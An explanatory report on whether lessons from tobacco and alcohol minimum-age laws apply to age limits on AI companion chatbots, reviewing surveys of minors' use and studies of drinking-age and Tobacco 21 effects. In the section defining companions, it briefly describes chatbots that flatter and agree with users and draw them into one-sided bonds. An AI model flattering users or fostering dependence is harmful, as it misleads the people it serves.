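# What minimum age laws for tobacco and alcohol suggest about age limits on AI companions

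## What are age limits on sale, and why compare AI companions with tobacco and alcohol?

An age limit on sale forbids businesses to supply a product to anyone below a set age. Tobacco and alcohol are familiar examples, with a minimum age that is commonly 18 and is 21 in the United States. Legislators in several countries now want similar limits for AI companions, which are chatbots designed or used for an ongoing personal, emotional or romantic relationship with the user. Some proposals would bar minors from the product altogether (access limits), while others would let minors use it but remove specified behaviours, such as flirting or professions of love (feature limits). Age limits on chatbots are too new for anyone to know much about their effects. Researchers have studied the limits on tobacco and alcohol for decades, but how far their findings apply to chatbots depends on how similar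 the cases are.

### How a minimum sale age works

A minimum sale age law bars sellers from supplying a product to anyone below a set age. Adults can still buy it, unlike under prohibition, and the legal duty falls on the seller. Some places also fine teenagers who buy, but sellers are the more practical target because there are far fewer shops than teenagers, shops stay in one place, and their owners have a licence and an income to lose.

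Such a law does nothing for anyone's health directly. Its effect has to pass along a chain:

rule → seller compliance → minors' access → minors' use → harm

Seller compliance is the share of minors' purchase attempts that sellers refuse, as the law requires. Inspectors measure it with test purchases, in which a supervised minor, or someone posing as one, tries to buy the product. High compliance reduces access only if minors cannot easily get the product another way, such as from an older friend or a shop in the next county. Switching to another source, product or place is called substitution. Reduced access lowers harm only if it leads minors to use the product less and their use was causing the harm.

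When an age limit fails modestly at each step, its overall effect is small. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 minors would use a product if nobody stopped them. Sellers refuse 70 of them, but 40 of those get it from friends and only 30 go without. A law with 70% compliance has then cut use by 30%. It may well have cut harm by less, because the 30 who go without probably cared least about the product, and the heaviest users are likely to be among the 40 who got it from friends.

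The chain does leave one thing out. A legal limit can change how parents and teenagers regard a product even where shops ignore it.

### What counts as an AI companion

AI companions are harder to define than cigarettes. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, defines them by how they are marketed. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), which covers eSafety's survey of children, counts a product as a companion if its maker presents it mainly as a source of friendship, emotional support or romance, as with Character.AI and Anima AI. It classes products marketed as tools for tasks, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, as assistants. These are general-purpose chatbots, though people can use them as companions too. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) instead defines a companion by its design. It has a character, either ready-made or invented by the user, that flatters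 and agrees with the user a great deal and draws them into a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond that feels mutual.

Neither test cleanly separates companions from assistants. Herbert and colleagues note that both kinds of product now offer memory, personalisation and humanlike conversation. In their data, half of the children who had used an assistant had used it for something personal or social, such as advice about their health, a talk about feelings or company. The share was slightly lower among children who had used a companion (45%), perhaps because some were reluctant to admit it. Companion users were more likely to want social things such as role play, flirting or a chat about their interests (43%, against 28% of assistant users), and assistant users were more likely to want personal advice (46% against 28%). But about a fifth of each group had talked about feelings or challenges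 in their lives. The breakdown for companions is based on only 77 children, so a larger sample could easily give different percentages.

In that survey, 78% of children had used an assistant, and about half of them, or 39% of all the children, had used one for personal or social purposes. Only 8% had ever used a companion. An age limit on products sold as companions would therefore miss most of the personal use, while a limit on every chatbot that can hold a personal conversation would also stop children from using assistants for homework.

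### How many minors use them

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of young people who had used an AI companion ranged from 8% to 72%, mostly because the questions differed. Herbert and colleagues showed 1,950 Australian children a list of products. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a survey for the American children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, Robb and Mann (2025) told 1,060 teenagers that companions were "like digital friends or characters" and that ChatGPT or Claude counted too, if they used it that way. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, for the Pew Research Center, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 1,458 teenagers what they did with chatbots of any kind; Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* gives the same poll's figures by product. Gallup polled more than 16,000 people in 16 countries, many of them adults, as Gault (2026) reported in *Massive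 New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 10 to 17, early 2026 | Used a product marketed as a companion in the past four weeks | 4% |
| Herbert and colleagues | The same children | Ever used such a product | 8% |
| Engadget, on Pew's poll | US, 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | Used Character.AI | 9% |
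| McClain and colleagues | The same teenagers | Got emotional support or advice from any chatbot | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | The same teenagers | Had casual conversations with any chatbot | 16% |
| Gault, on Gallup's poll | 16 countries, 15 to 22, 2026 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13 to 17, spring 2025 | Used a companion, ChatGPT included, for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
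| Robb and Mann | The same teenagers | Ever used a companion, ChatGPT included | 72% |

The 72% figure needs the most careful interpretation, because in the same survey 46% of teenagers viewed companions as a tool or program, while 9% used one as a friend and 8% for romance or flirting. The Australian figure of 8% may be too low. The children were recruited through their parents from an online panel, and some may not have reported using products they were hiding. Only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it.

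Some groups of minors also use companions more than others. Herbert and colleagues found that 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used one, as had 27% of teenagers who described themselves as gay, bisexual or otherwise not straight, though the latter group numbered only 96. Any effects of companions on minors, good or bad, therefore fall disproportionately on these two groups.

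Chatbots in the wider sense are now common. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used one. Of those who used AI in any form, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of the whole age group. This is far above Pew's 12%, but the surveys differ in wording, ages and date. Questions that combine advice and support also produce high figures, about 40% of young people in England according to AFP's *English youngsters turn to AI for advice* (2025) and 30% in New Zealand according to the online safety organisation Netsafe (2026).

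Most of these services already have a nominal age limit. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet 36% of American 9-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

A shop assistant can look at a customer and ask for ID, but an online service needs age assurance, the general name for any method of establishing a user's age. In self-declaration, the user states an age or birth date and nobody checks it. Age estimation uses software to infer a likely age from a face, a conversation or account behaviour. Age verification confirms the age using a document, a bank record or another trusted source. These methods differ widely in error, cost and intrusion. eSafety questioned Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI in October 2025 and found that all four relied on self-declaration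 or app store ratings. Character.AI has since introduced age assurance measures for Australian users.

### Who treats companions as a health matter

The argument that AI companions belong with products that damage health, rather than with software, comes chiefly from Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall, and the Brookings Institution, the Washington think tank that published her policy brief. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) notes that a new drug takes about nine years to reach the American market and a medical device about seven, because the regulator requires proof of safety first, while software is released with hardly any scrutiny. The article argues that companions harm children's health because they lack guardrails, are addictive by design, and replace real relationships at an age when children are learning to form them.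 Health regulation keeps harmful products off the market, so if it covered companions, a ban on access for minors would be an ordinary regulatory tool.

Bernstein (2026) also argues in *From Bans to Recalls* that no company can make its companion safe on its own, because it would lose users to rivals that chase engagement. She describes the proposed bans for minors as recalls in effect, because the product comes off the market until its maker has redesigned it and shown that it is safe. The brief and the Brookings article are so similar that they should count as one argument.

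Bernstein's essay *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* draws instead on five measures from social media law: minimum ages, duties of care, curbs on addictive features, risk assessments and parental controls. She wants legislators to act before companions become a normal part of childhood and companies have a large business to defend, though she accepts that this risks shutting out benefits nobody has discovered yet. She thinks the rules should apply wherever a bot has humanlike features, in ChatGPT and Gemini as well as Character.AI. A minimum age could be temporary if the balance of risk and benefit changes.

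Others have made related comparisons. *We built AI friends but forgot the safeguards*, published in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, compares companions to gambling and argues that age bans may help only alongside reforms to chatbot design and mental health care. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) describes a proposal that the US Food and Drug Administration regulate therapy chatbots as medical devices.

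The comparisons in these arguments are mostly with drugs, devices, recalls and social media, but tobacco and alcohol are a better fit for the policy legislators have in mind. A drug regulator keeps an untested medicine from everyone, and a recall normally takes a faulty product away from everyone until the maker fixes it. A minimum sale age leaves the product unchanged and available to adults, but requires sellers to identify customers who are too young. A ban on companions for minors has the same form, whatever its supporters call it, so the record of tobacco and alcohol age limits is a closer test of whether it would work.

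The comparison is far from perfect. A tobacconist can't track a packet after selling it, whereas a chatbot company runs every conversation on its own servers and can refuse, monitor or change the product at any moment. But there may be no sale at all, and the company never sees its customer.

Some reject the approach outright. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, argues that bans would deprive young people of legitimate uses, force companies into troublesome age verification and often cover general-purpose chatbots. ITIF's later paper *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) opposes age checks for all users and what it calls the "addiction" narrative. It prefers parental controls and a flag that marks a user as a child.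 Much of this disagreement is about whether companions benefit minors, which nobody claims about cigarettes.

### How researchers measure what an age limit did

Smoking and drinking rates change for many reasons, including taxes and fashion, so a fall after a new law is weak evidence on its own that the law caused it. Researchers mostly use two study designs to separate the law's effect from other causes.

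Difference-in-differences compares the change in a place that adopted a law with the change over the same years in a place that did not. Suppose State A adopts Tobacco 21, the name for laws that raise the minimum sale age for tobacco from 18 or 19 to 21, while neighbouring State B stays at 18. Before the law, 20% of people aged 18 to 20 smoke in A and 22% in B. Two years later, 14% smoke in A and 19% in B. Smoking fell by 6 percentage points in A and by 3 in B, which had no new law, so the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 6 − 3 = 3 points. The two states need not start at the same level, but the estimate is valid only if smoking in A would have followed the same trend as in B without the law. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two states moved together in earlier years. The estimate would be wrong if A also introduced a cigarette tax in the same year. It would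 also be wrong if researchers used sales figures instead of smoking rates and young people from A drove to B to buy cigarettes, because those purchases would be counted in B instead of A and make the law look more effective than it was.

Regression discontinuity compares people just below and just above the age limit under a law already in force. Suppose the drinking age is 21, and the share of people who drank in the past month rises by half a point with each month of age, reaching 50% among those one month short of 21. On that trend, 50.5% of people who have just turned 21 should be drinkers, but a survey finds 56%. People a month apart in age are otherwise much alike, so the extra 5.5 points are the estimated effect of becoming a legal buyer. The method doesn't need a second state for comparison, but it does assume that nothing else affecting drinking changes at 21, and birthday parties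 can distort the estimate. It also measures the effect only at the age limit, so researchers can learn little from it about 15-year-olds. If a law had put a whole generation off drinking, a comparison of states could show a clear effect even if drinking hardly jumped at 21.

### Five conditions for a limit on AI companions

An age limit on AI companions would have to reduce harm through the same steps, and it can do so with acceptable drawbacks only if five conditions hold.

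1. Services can tell who is a minor. Mistakes run in both directions here, since a check can let a 15-year-old through and turn a 25-year-old away.
2. Services face a credible penalty for letting minors in. A company that can recognise minors may still prefer to keep them, particularly if its rivals do. A large fine that nobody expects to pay changes little, and some of the companies are abroad.
3. Refused minors have few easy and worse alternatives. A teenager whom one companion turns away may open a general-purpose chatbot, find a companion with fewer safeguards, or talk to a friend. Only some of these moves defeat the purpose of the law, and a switch to something safer would count as a success.
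4. Less use means less harm. In Gallup's poll the people who used AI as a friend were also lonelier, but Gault quotes the researchers' own warning that they cannot tell which led to which. If lonely teenagers seek out companions, a ban could take away the companion and leave the loneliness.
5. The cost to adults, and to minors who benefit, is acceptable. Adults may have to prove their age to use a lawful product, with some loss of privacy. Some minors would lose a thing they value: among the teenagers who had used companions in the survey by Robb and Mann, 39% said they had applied social skills practised there in real life. How much of this loss is worth bearing is partly a question of values, and better data will not settle it.

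## Did a higher drinking age reduce drinking and deaths?

American states have changed their drinking ages often and at different times, so researchers have had many chances to study how the limit affects young people. Most of the evidence indicates that a limit of 21 saves lives among people aged 18 to 20. The number of lives saved is much less certain, and two researchers have argued that the federal campaign to raise every state's drinking age to 21 achieved almost nothing.

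### How the limit fell and rose again

When Prohibition ended in 1933, states could regulate alcohol as they liked. Miron and Tetelbaum (2009), in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, count 32 states that set the minimum age at 21 and 16 that set it between 18 and 20. Those limits changed little until the late 1960s. Between 1970 and 1975, 29 states lowered theirs, according to Toomey, Rosenfeld and Wagenaar (1996), in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age*. The voting age had just dropped to 18, and a popular argument was that anyone old enough to die in Vietnam was old enough to buy alcohol.

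Researchers soon reported more crashes among teenagers in the states that had lowered the drinking age, and citizens' groups began to press for a return to 21. Michigan went back in 1978, Illinois in 1980, Maryland in 1982 and New Jersey in January 1983. The Constitution leaves most alcohol regulation to the states, so Congress used federal funding to put pressure on the others. Under the Federal Uniform Drinking Age Act of July 1984, a state would lose part of its federal highway funds unless it raised its limit to 21 by October 1986. According to *The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, a review of that federal agency's work, the condition covered purchase and public possession. It did not require states to ban 19-year-olds from drinking at home.

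Some states raised the age reluctantly. South Dakota sued and lost in 1987, when the Supreme Court held that the sum at stake was too small to count as compulsion. Texas and Kansas passed laws that let the age drop back if the federal penalty expired. By the end of 1988, every state had a drinking age of 21.

### Comparing states that changed the age

*Effects of Minimum Drinking Age Laws* (Wagenaar and Toomey, 2002) searched for every study of the drinking age published between 1960 and 1999 and found 241 analyses. It rated an analysis as higher quality if it followed outcomes over time, had a comparison group, and used a random sample or a complete count. Of the 79 higher-quality analyses of traffic crashes, 46 found significantly fewer crashes with a higher drinking age. The other 33 found no significant difference.

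This tally doesn't measure the size of the effects, and the 46 results are not independent confirmations, because many of the analyses cover the same states and years. But if the drinking age made no difference, chance should have produced about two significant results in each direction. It is very hard to explain 46 significant results in favour of the law and none against it by chance, even if journals were somewhat more likely to publish favourable results.

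Temple University's *Setting the Minimum Legal Drinking Age at 21 Years* (2019) cites a review of 33 studies. In the median study, crashes likely to have involved alcohol fell by 17% after a state raised its drinking age and rose by 8% after a state lowered it.

The evidence that a higher drinking age reduces drinking is weaker than the evidence that it reduces crashes. Only 11 of the 33 higher-quality analyses in Wagenaar and Toomey's review found that people drank less under a higher limit, and one found that they drank more. Measurement probably explains part of the difference, since police record fatal crashes whereas most drinking data come from people's own reports. The law may also have changed where young people drank. Someone who drinks at a friend's house instead of a bar across town may drink just as much without having to drive home.

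### What happens at the 21st birthday

*The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2007) compared people just under and just over the age limit of 21 (a regression discontinuity design) instead of comparing states.

They first had to show that the birthday affects drinking, since otherwise a change in deaths could have nothing to do with alcohol. In survey data, the number of days people drink rises by 21% at the age limit. They then looked for a matching jump in deaths. Conversable Economist's *The case against reducing the drinking age* (2011) reproduces a chart from their later work that shows one. The trend line for motor vehicle deaths falls gradually from age 18 to 21, jumps sharply at 21, and then falls gradually again until 23.

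Deaths from all causes jump by 9%. Motor vehicle deaths rise by 14%, suicides by 15%, and alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths by 30%. Deaths from internal causes, such as disease, hardly jump in the chart. This is reassuring because a flaw in the method would probably have made these deaths jump too.

Dividing one result by the other gives the implied relationship between drinking and death:

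9% more deaths ÷ 21% more drinking days ≈ 0.43

Carpenter and Dobkin estimate that a 1% increase in drinking days raises a young adult's risk of death by about 0.4%. If the relationship is proportional, a policy that cut drinking days by 10% would cut deaths in this age group by about 4%.

This ratio needs more assumptions than the two figures that go into it. It assumes that deaths rise at 21 only because of drinking, but people that age can also get into bars and clubs and may stay out later. If late nights cause some of the deaths, the 9% is still an effect of the law, but drinking accounts for less of it. The ratio also uses days as the measure of drinking, so it would be misleading if people drank more on each occasion too. Unlike the 9%, the ratio depends on survey answers. In an earlier draft of a paper on crime, Carpenter and Dobkin reported that people just over 21 drank on 70% more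 days than those just under. Using 70% instead of 21% would make the ratio for deaths 0.13. People under 21 may also be less willing to admit to drinking, in which case part of the reported increase comes from more honest answers.

Crime also rises at 21. Carpenter and Dobkin (2015), in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Crime*, used data on nearly every arrest in California from 1979 to 2006, including each person's age in days. They fitted separate curves to arrests below and above 21 and adjusted for the spike in arrests that occurs around birthdays at any age. Arrests were 5.9% higher just over 21, an increase of 90 a year per 10,000 people from a base of 1,543. Arrests rose by 26% for drunk driving, 29% for drunkenness, 7% for robbery and 6% for aggravated assault, and by much less for property crime and drugs. Arrests for liquor law violations fell by 80% because possession of alcohol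 stops being an offence at 21, so the total understates how much other offending rose.

Arrests could rise at 21 without any rise in crime if drinkers are easier to catch. Carpenter and Dobkin think this is a minor problem, since it is hard to see why alcohol would make people easier to catch for assault but not for theft. They also considered whether 21-year-olds were just drinking in more public places, but most of the extra assaults happened in people's homes. A harder problem is that Californians can also buy handguns at 21. That may explain some of the rise in robberies and weapons offences, but it is a less plausible explanation for the rise in drunk driving.

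Later data confirm part of the finding on deaths. *Alcohol-Induced Deaths and the Minimum Legal Drinking Age* (DeSimone, 2017) repeated the analysis for 2007 to 2015. Deaths with a directly alcoholic cause on the certificate, such as poisoning, jumped by 30% to 50% at 21, with no consistent jump at any other age from 17 to 25. But such causes appear on only about 4% of death certificates at these ages, so even a 40% jump in them would raise the overall death rate by 1% or 2%. Most of the 9% increase that Carpenter and Dobkin found came from crashes and suicides. In DeSimone's data, the increases in suicides and in crash deaths with no alcohol on the certificate were no longer statistically significant, though the data could have missed small effects. Even so, the 9% describes deaths between 1997 and 2004 and may be too high for young people now.

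The absolute effect on any one person is small. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2011) estimates it from both the discontinuity at age 21 and changes in state laws. According to Conversable Economist's summary, both methods imply that lowering the age to 18 would cause about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 people in the age group, or one for every 12,500. Most of those 12,500 would have legal access to alcohol without coming to serious harm. To help weigh this, the paper estimates the cost of deaths and injuries per drink at about $15 for the drinker and $2.63 for everyone else, so the drinker bears about 85% of the cost. The case for the limit therefore depends heavily on whether the state should protect people aged 18 to 20 from their own choices, and such protection is easier to defend for a 13-year-old.

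### The case against

The US traffic safety agency credits the drinking age of 21 with saving 21,887 lives up to 2002. Miron and Tetelbaum think the true number is far lower. Their first reason is that traffic deaths among young people had been falling since 1969, well before most states raised the age, and cars and medical care were improving throughout. Deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds also fell sharply in California, where the drinking age had been 21 all along.

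Their more serious argument comes from a comparison of states. They began with an influential earlier study by the economist Thomas Dee, who had found that a limit of 21 cut traffic deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds by at least 9%. Like Dee, they compared each state before and after it changed its drinking age, adjusting for nationwide changes from year to year, each state's own trend, and factors such as unemployment, beer taxes and seat belt laws. Using data from 1976 to 2005, and also adjusting for miles driven and drink-driving limits, they found a reduction of about 8%. They then grouped the states by when each had changed its drinking age.

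| States included | Estimated change in traffic deaths, ages 18 to 20 | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All states | −8% | −14% to −2% |
| All except Illinois, Maryland, Michigan and New Jersey | −3.5% | −11% to +4% |
| Only states that changed in 1984 or later | −6% | −13% to +1% |
| Only states that changed in 1985 or later | −1% | −8% to +6% |

The estimates are Miron and Tetelbaum's, and the ranges follow from their standard errors.

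Splitting the states this way matters because a state that raises its drinking age unprompted may be responding to public anger about drunk driving, in which case drivers and police may be changing their behaviour anyway. A state that raises it to keep its highway money is not responding to that anger, so it provides a better test of the law itself. In the states that changed after 1984, the effect nearly disappears.

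The effect also seemed to fade. In states that raised the drinking age before 1984, deaths fell by 17% in the year of the change, but one to two years later the estimated reduction was only 5% and no longer statistically significant. Miron and Tetelbaum suggest that the law disrupted how 18- to 20-year-olds got alcohol, but that they soon found other ways to get it. In states that raised the age after 1984, deaths were about 10% higher one to two years after the change. The law also had little effect on drinking in high school. The share of final-year students who drank was only about 4% higher with a drinking age of 18.

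These results should lower confidence in the official count of lives saved, but they fall well short of showing that the law did nothing. The range for the states that changed after 1984 is wide enough to include an 8% reduction, the same as the estimate for the whole country. The estimate also changes from 6% to 1% when the sample loses only the few states that changed in 1984, so Miron and Tetelbaum's result depends on a handful of states, much as Dee's did. The 10% increase is hard to attribute to the law, because deaths in those states were rising before the change, and whatever was driving them up could also have hidden a benefit.

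Another possible explanation, which Miron and Tetelbaum raise, is that states acting on their own put more effort into enforcement. If so, the later states got little from the law because they did little to make shops and bars obey it. A nationally mandated age limit on AI companions could likewise achieve little if the authorities who have to enforce it never wanted it.

### How well the evidence survives

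Half of the evidence in Carpenter and Dobkin's 2011 paper comes from the same changes in state law, so the paper does not settle the argument about early and late states. The jump at 21 is a better reply because it doesn't depend on when or why any state acted, and it was still there long after the supposed effect had faded.

Miron and Tetelbaum make two objections to it, both in a footnote. One is that other things change around 21, such as starting work and commuting by car. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use*, a study of fatally injured drivers aged 16 to 25, also lists leaving education and starting a family, but concludes that such changes are unlikely to explain such a sharp break. That seems right, since people start jobs at many different ages and few start on their birthday.

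The other, stronger objection is that young people may go through a dangerous period when they first get legal access to alcohol, whatever the age. If so, setting the limit at 21 instead of 18 would delay deaths by three years without preventing them. Evidence from Canada, where the provinces set the age at 18 or 19, is consistent with part of this. *The Mechanisms of Alcohol Control* (Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman, 2016) found that the Canadian limits significantly reduce deaths among young men, with much smaller effects on women. The effect is therefore not limited to a drinking age of 21, but this finding alone doesn't show whether the limits prevent deaths or delay them.

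If the jump at 21 reflected only a brief dangerous period after people gain legal access to alcohol, it should fade quickly. In the California data, the increase in arrests lasts at least a year and perhaps two. Carpenter and Dobkin add that very few people have their first drink at 21, so inexperience with alcohol is an unlikely cause. This evidence makes it less likely that a higher drinking age only postpones harm, but a year or two is not long enough to rule that out.

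Kaestner and Yarnoff (2009), in *Long Term Effects of Minimum Legal Drinking Age Laws*, compared adults born between 1960 and 1975 who could drink legally from 18 with those who had to wait until 21. The participants were about 35 on average when surveyed. Men who could drink legally from 18 drank 20% to 30% more as adults and had 10% more fatal accidents. There was no meaningful difference among women. If this is correct, the limit did more than delay drinking, at least for men. The jump at 21 would then understate the limit's benefit, because people just under and just over 21 share any lasting effect.

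The estimate of 20% to 30% may well be too high. It would be surprising if a law that changed drinking among high school seniors by about 4% changed drinking among men in their thirties by more than 20%. Kaestner and Yarnoff also relied on states that changed their laws at different times, so the same doubt about why some states moved first applies to their study. They controlled for trends in each state, but such controls can't remove every difference between generations. The study is still evidence against the idea that the benefits end at 21.

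### What these findings can say about younger teenagers

The jump at 21 measures the effect of legal access on young adults who could already get alcohol illegally. In the purchase attempts that Wagenaar and Toomey reviewed, between 44% and 97% of outlets sold alcohol to young-looking buyers without asking for identification, and friends and family supply it too. The 21% increase in drinking days is therefore the difference between a ban that was easy to evade and no ban. A stricter ban might have had a larger effect, though it might also have mainly reached people who would drink whatever the law said.

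Comparing people just under and just over 21 can't show what a limit does for 14-year-olds. They differ from people who are nearly 21 in most relevant ways, since they don't drive, are rarely in bars, and usually have an adult controlling their money and their evenings. Their access to alcohol also hardly changes when someone older turns 21 and can buy it legally.

The little evidence on younger teenagers is mixed. Miron and Tetelbaum found about 9% more deaths among drivers aged 17 and under in states with a limit of 21. They suggest that police may have spread their attention over more age groups, or that 17-year-olds with four years to wait saw less point in obeying the law. Kaestner and Yarnoff cite an earlier study in which Cook and Moore found that people who had lived at 14 in a state with a drinking age of 18 were 7% more likely to binge drink frequently in their twenties. Kaestner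 and Yarnoff question how much this shows, since few 14-year-olds drink and many of the states changed their laws before those children turned 18. Laws on AI companions mostly concern this younger group, so even a firm finding about 20-year-olds would be only indirect evidence about such laws.

Age limits on alcohol are also unusually easy to evaluate. A fatal crash happens within hours of the drinking that caused it, and the authorities record every death along with the victim's exact age. Hospitals keep similar records. In *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Morbidity in the United States*, Carpenter and Dobkin (2017) showed that emergency visits rise at age 21 by 71 a year per 10,000 people. Even with these records, economists still disagree after decades about what the 1984 act achieved.

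The harms people fear from AI companions, such as loneliness, dependence and poor social development, would mostly build up over months or years, and nobody records them the way deaths are recorded. An age limit on companions could therefore work as well as the drinking age without showing up in the statistics. There is little alcohol research on this kind of harm either. Wagenaar and Toomey found only one higher-quality study of the drinking age and social, academic or employment problems, and it had no significant results.

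## Did higher age limits on tobacco reduce youth smoking?

Raising the minimum sale age for tobacco from 18 to 21 probably reduced smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds, by 2 to 4 percentage points according to most of the better studies. The evidence for younger teenagers is much weaker. Most of the studies ask young people whether they smoke, and a law against selling them cigarettes may also make them less willing to admit it.

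### From one town to the whole country

At least 14 states had a minimum tobacco age of 21 or above by 1920, long before the laws known as Tobacco 21, according to *Do State Tobacco 21 Laws Work?* by Hansen, McNichols and colleagues (2021). Many states lowered their limits in the 1950s and 1960s after lobbying by the tobacco industry, and by the 1980s none had a limit of 21. In 1992 Congress made some federal funding for substance abuse programmes conditional on states setting a limit of 18, much as it had used highway money to raise the drinking age.

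The modern campaign began in Needham, Massachusetts, which raised its tobacco age limit to 21 in 2005. New York City followed in 2014, and Hawaii and California became the first states to do so in 2016. Congress raised the limit to 21 nationwide on 20 December 2019. A study protocol, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Tobacco 21 Laws to Reduce Underage Access*, counts more than 500 local laws and 19 state laws before then. The terms of these state and local laws varied. *State and Territorial Laws Prohibiting Sales of Tobacco Products to Persons* (Marynak, Mahoney and colleagues, 2020) mentions exemptions for the military, phase-in periods, and penalties for young people who bought or possessed tobacco.

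Supporters of these laws made two main arguments. The first was that many people become addicted between the ages of 18 and 20. Hansen and colleagues cite figures showing that 46% of adult smokers smoked every day before they were 18, and nearly 80% did before they were 21. The second was that a higher limit would leave younger pupils with fewer suppliers. More than three-quarters of smokers aged 16 and 17 got their cigarettes from other people, often from classmates who had turned 18 and could buy them legally, whereas few 21-year-olds are still at school. In 2015 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, forecast that a national limit of 21 would eventually cut the number of people who start smoking by 15% among 18- to 20-year-olds and by 25% among 15- to 17-year-olds, although it was already illegal to sell to the younger group. Philip Morris had warned in a 1986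 strategy brief that such a limit "could gut our key young adult market".

Researchers have learned more from the state and local laws than from the federal one, because the federal law left no states without a higher age limit to use for comparison, and the pandemic began within three months of it. It is also unclear how strictly officials enforced the federal law at first. Abouk, De and Pesko (2024), in *Estimating the Effects of Tobacco-21 on Youth Tobacco Use and Sales*, note that by November 2022 the Food and Drug Administration had still not issued the rule it needed for full enforcement. One analysis by Friedman and Pesko that included the federal law found roughly 60% less established smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds. But Davies, Bogdanovica and colleagues (2024), in their systematic review *What is the Relationship Between Raising the Minimum Legal Sales Age*, judged that estimate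 to be at serious risk of bias, and it is far larger than the estimates from earlier laws.

### What young people reported

The main studies all use difference-in-differences, comparing the change in smoking where a law took effect with the change elsewhere. Hansen and colleagues used data from 2009 to 2019 from a large federal health survey of adults. As a check, they looked for an effect among people aged 21 and over, whom the laws did not cover, and found nothing that undermined their result. Friedman and Wu (2020) used data up to 2016 to study local laws in metropolitan areas. Abouk and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2019 from Monitoring the Future, an annual survey of about 50,000 school pupils.

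Cotti, DeCicca and Nesson (2024), in *The Effects of Tobacco 21 Laws on Smoking and Vaping*, used a federal study that surveyed the same people several times between 2013 and 2019. Unlike the others, they could compare each person's answers before and after a law instead of comparing different samples. In some of their models, they also subtracted any change among 21- to 25-year-olds in the same state, in case smoking there was falling for other reasons.

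*Expanding the evidence base* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven such estimates from four studies, including those by Cotti, Abouk, and Friedman and Wu, but not the one by Hansen.

| Source | Ages | Change in share who smoke, percentage points (approximate 95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues | 18 to 20 | −2.5 to −3.9, depending on the model |
| Friedman and Wu, local laws only | 18 to 20 | −3.1 (−5.5 to −0.6) |
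| Cotti and colleagues, simpler model | 18 to 20 | −1.9 (−3.3 to −0.5) |
| Cotti and colleagues, with older comparison group | 18 to 20 | −2.6 (−4.6 to −0.6) |
| Abouk and colleagues | 12th grade, mostly 17 and 18 | −2.1 (−4.0 to −0.1) |
| Abouk and colleagues | 8th and 10th grade, mostly 13 to 16 | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| Cotti and colleagues, simpler model | 12 to 17 | +0.6 (−0.2 to +1.4) |
| Li and colleagues, pooled | 11 to 20 | −1 (−3 to +0.3) |

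The estimates for 18- to 20-year-olds are similar. About 19% of that age group smoked in the data that Cotti and colleagues used, so a fall of 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points means 10% to 14% fewer smokers. The pooled estimate is smaller and not statistically significant, partly because it includes children as young as 11, few of whom smoke.

The studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they evaluate many of the same laws. Five of the nine jurisdictions that Cotti and colleagues could evaluate adopted their laws in the second half of 2019, so most of the post-law data come from the other four: California, Oregon, Maine and Washington DC. The result for 12th graders also depends on which data are included. When Abouk and colleagues started their data in 2010 instead of 2012, the estimated fall shrank to 1.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. It shrank to 1.2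 points when they kept only the states that the survey had visited every year. They found fewer pupils who had smoked once or twice, but no clear fall in regular smoking. Preventing pupils from trying cigarettes may prevent addiction later, but the health benefit depends on whether those pupils would have kept smoking.

An odd result from the same federal health survey is another reason for caution. Qiu and Sung (2026), in *Beyond Tobacco Prevention*, used much the same method as Hansen and colleagues and found that the laws reduced obesity among 18- to 20-year-olds by 2.1 percentage points, mostly among people who had never smoked. They suggest that people who avoid smoking, and their friends, form healthier habits. That may explain part of the result, but the fall in obesity is more than half as large as the fall in smoking, and average weight did not change. Young people in the states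 that adopted these laws may also have been getting healthier anyway, in which case the method would exaggerate the fall in smoking too.

The wider literature is mixed. Davies and colleagues reviewed 23 studies with 34 estimates of the laws' effects on smoking or cigarette sales. Sixteen estimates showed significant reductions, 14 showed no significant effect, one showed more smoking, and three were not tested for significance. Of the analyses that covered many places, 71% found a benefit, compared with 18% of those that covered a single city or state. Local events can easily distort results from a single place, and buyers can evade a town's law by driving to the next town. The reviewers rated the evidence for 18- to 20-year-olds as moderate quality.

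The laws at least changed how young smokers got cigarettes. Before the laws, 89% of the smokers aged 18 to 20 in Cotti and colleagues' data bought their own. The laws cut this share by about 33 percentage points, and cut the share who bought their own in their home state by about 44 points. But smokers who relied on friends or crossed a state line instead did not necessarily smoke less.

### What shop sales can show

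Sales records don't depend on people answering honestly. Abouk and colleagues analysed scanner data from 26,269 shops between 2012 and 2019. Across all areas, cigarette sales fell by about 7% after a law took effect, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13%. E-cigarette sales showed no statistically significant change.

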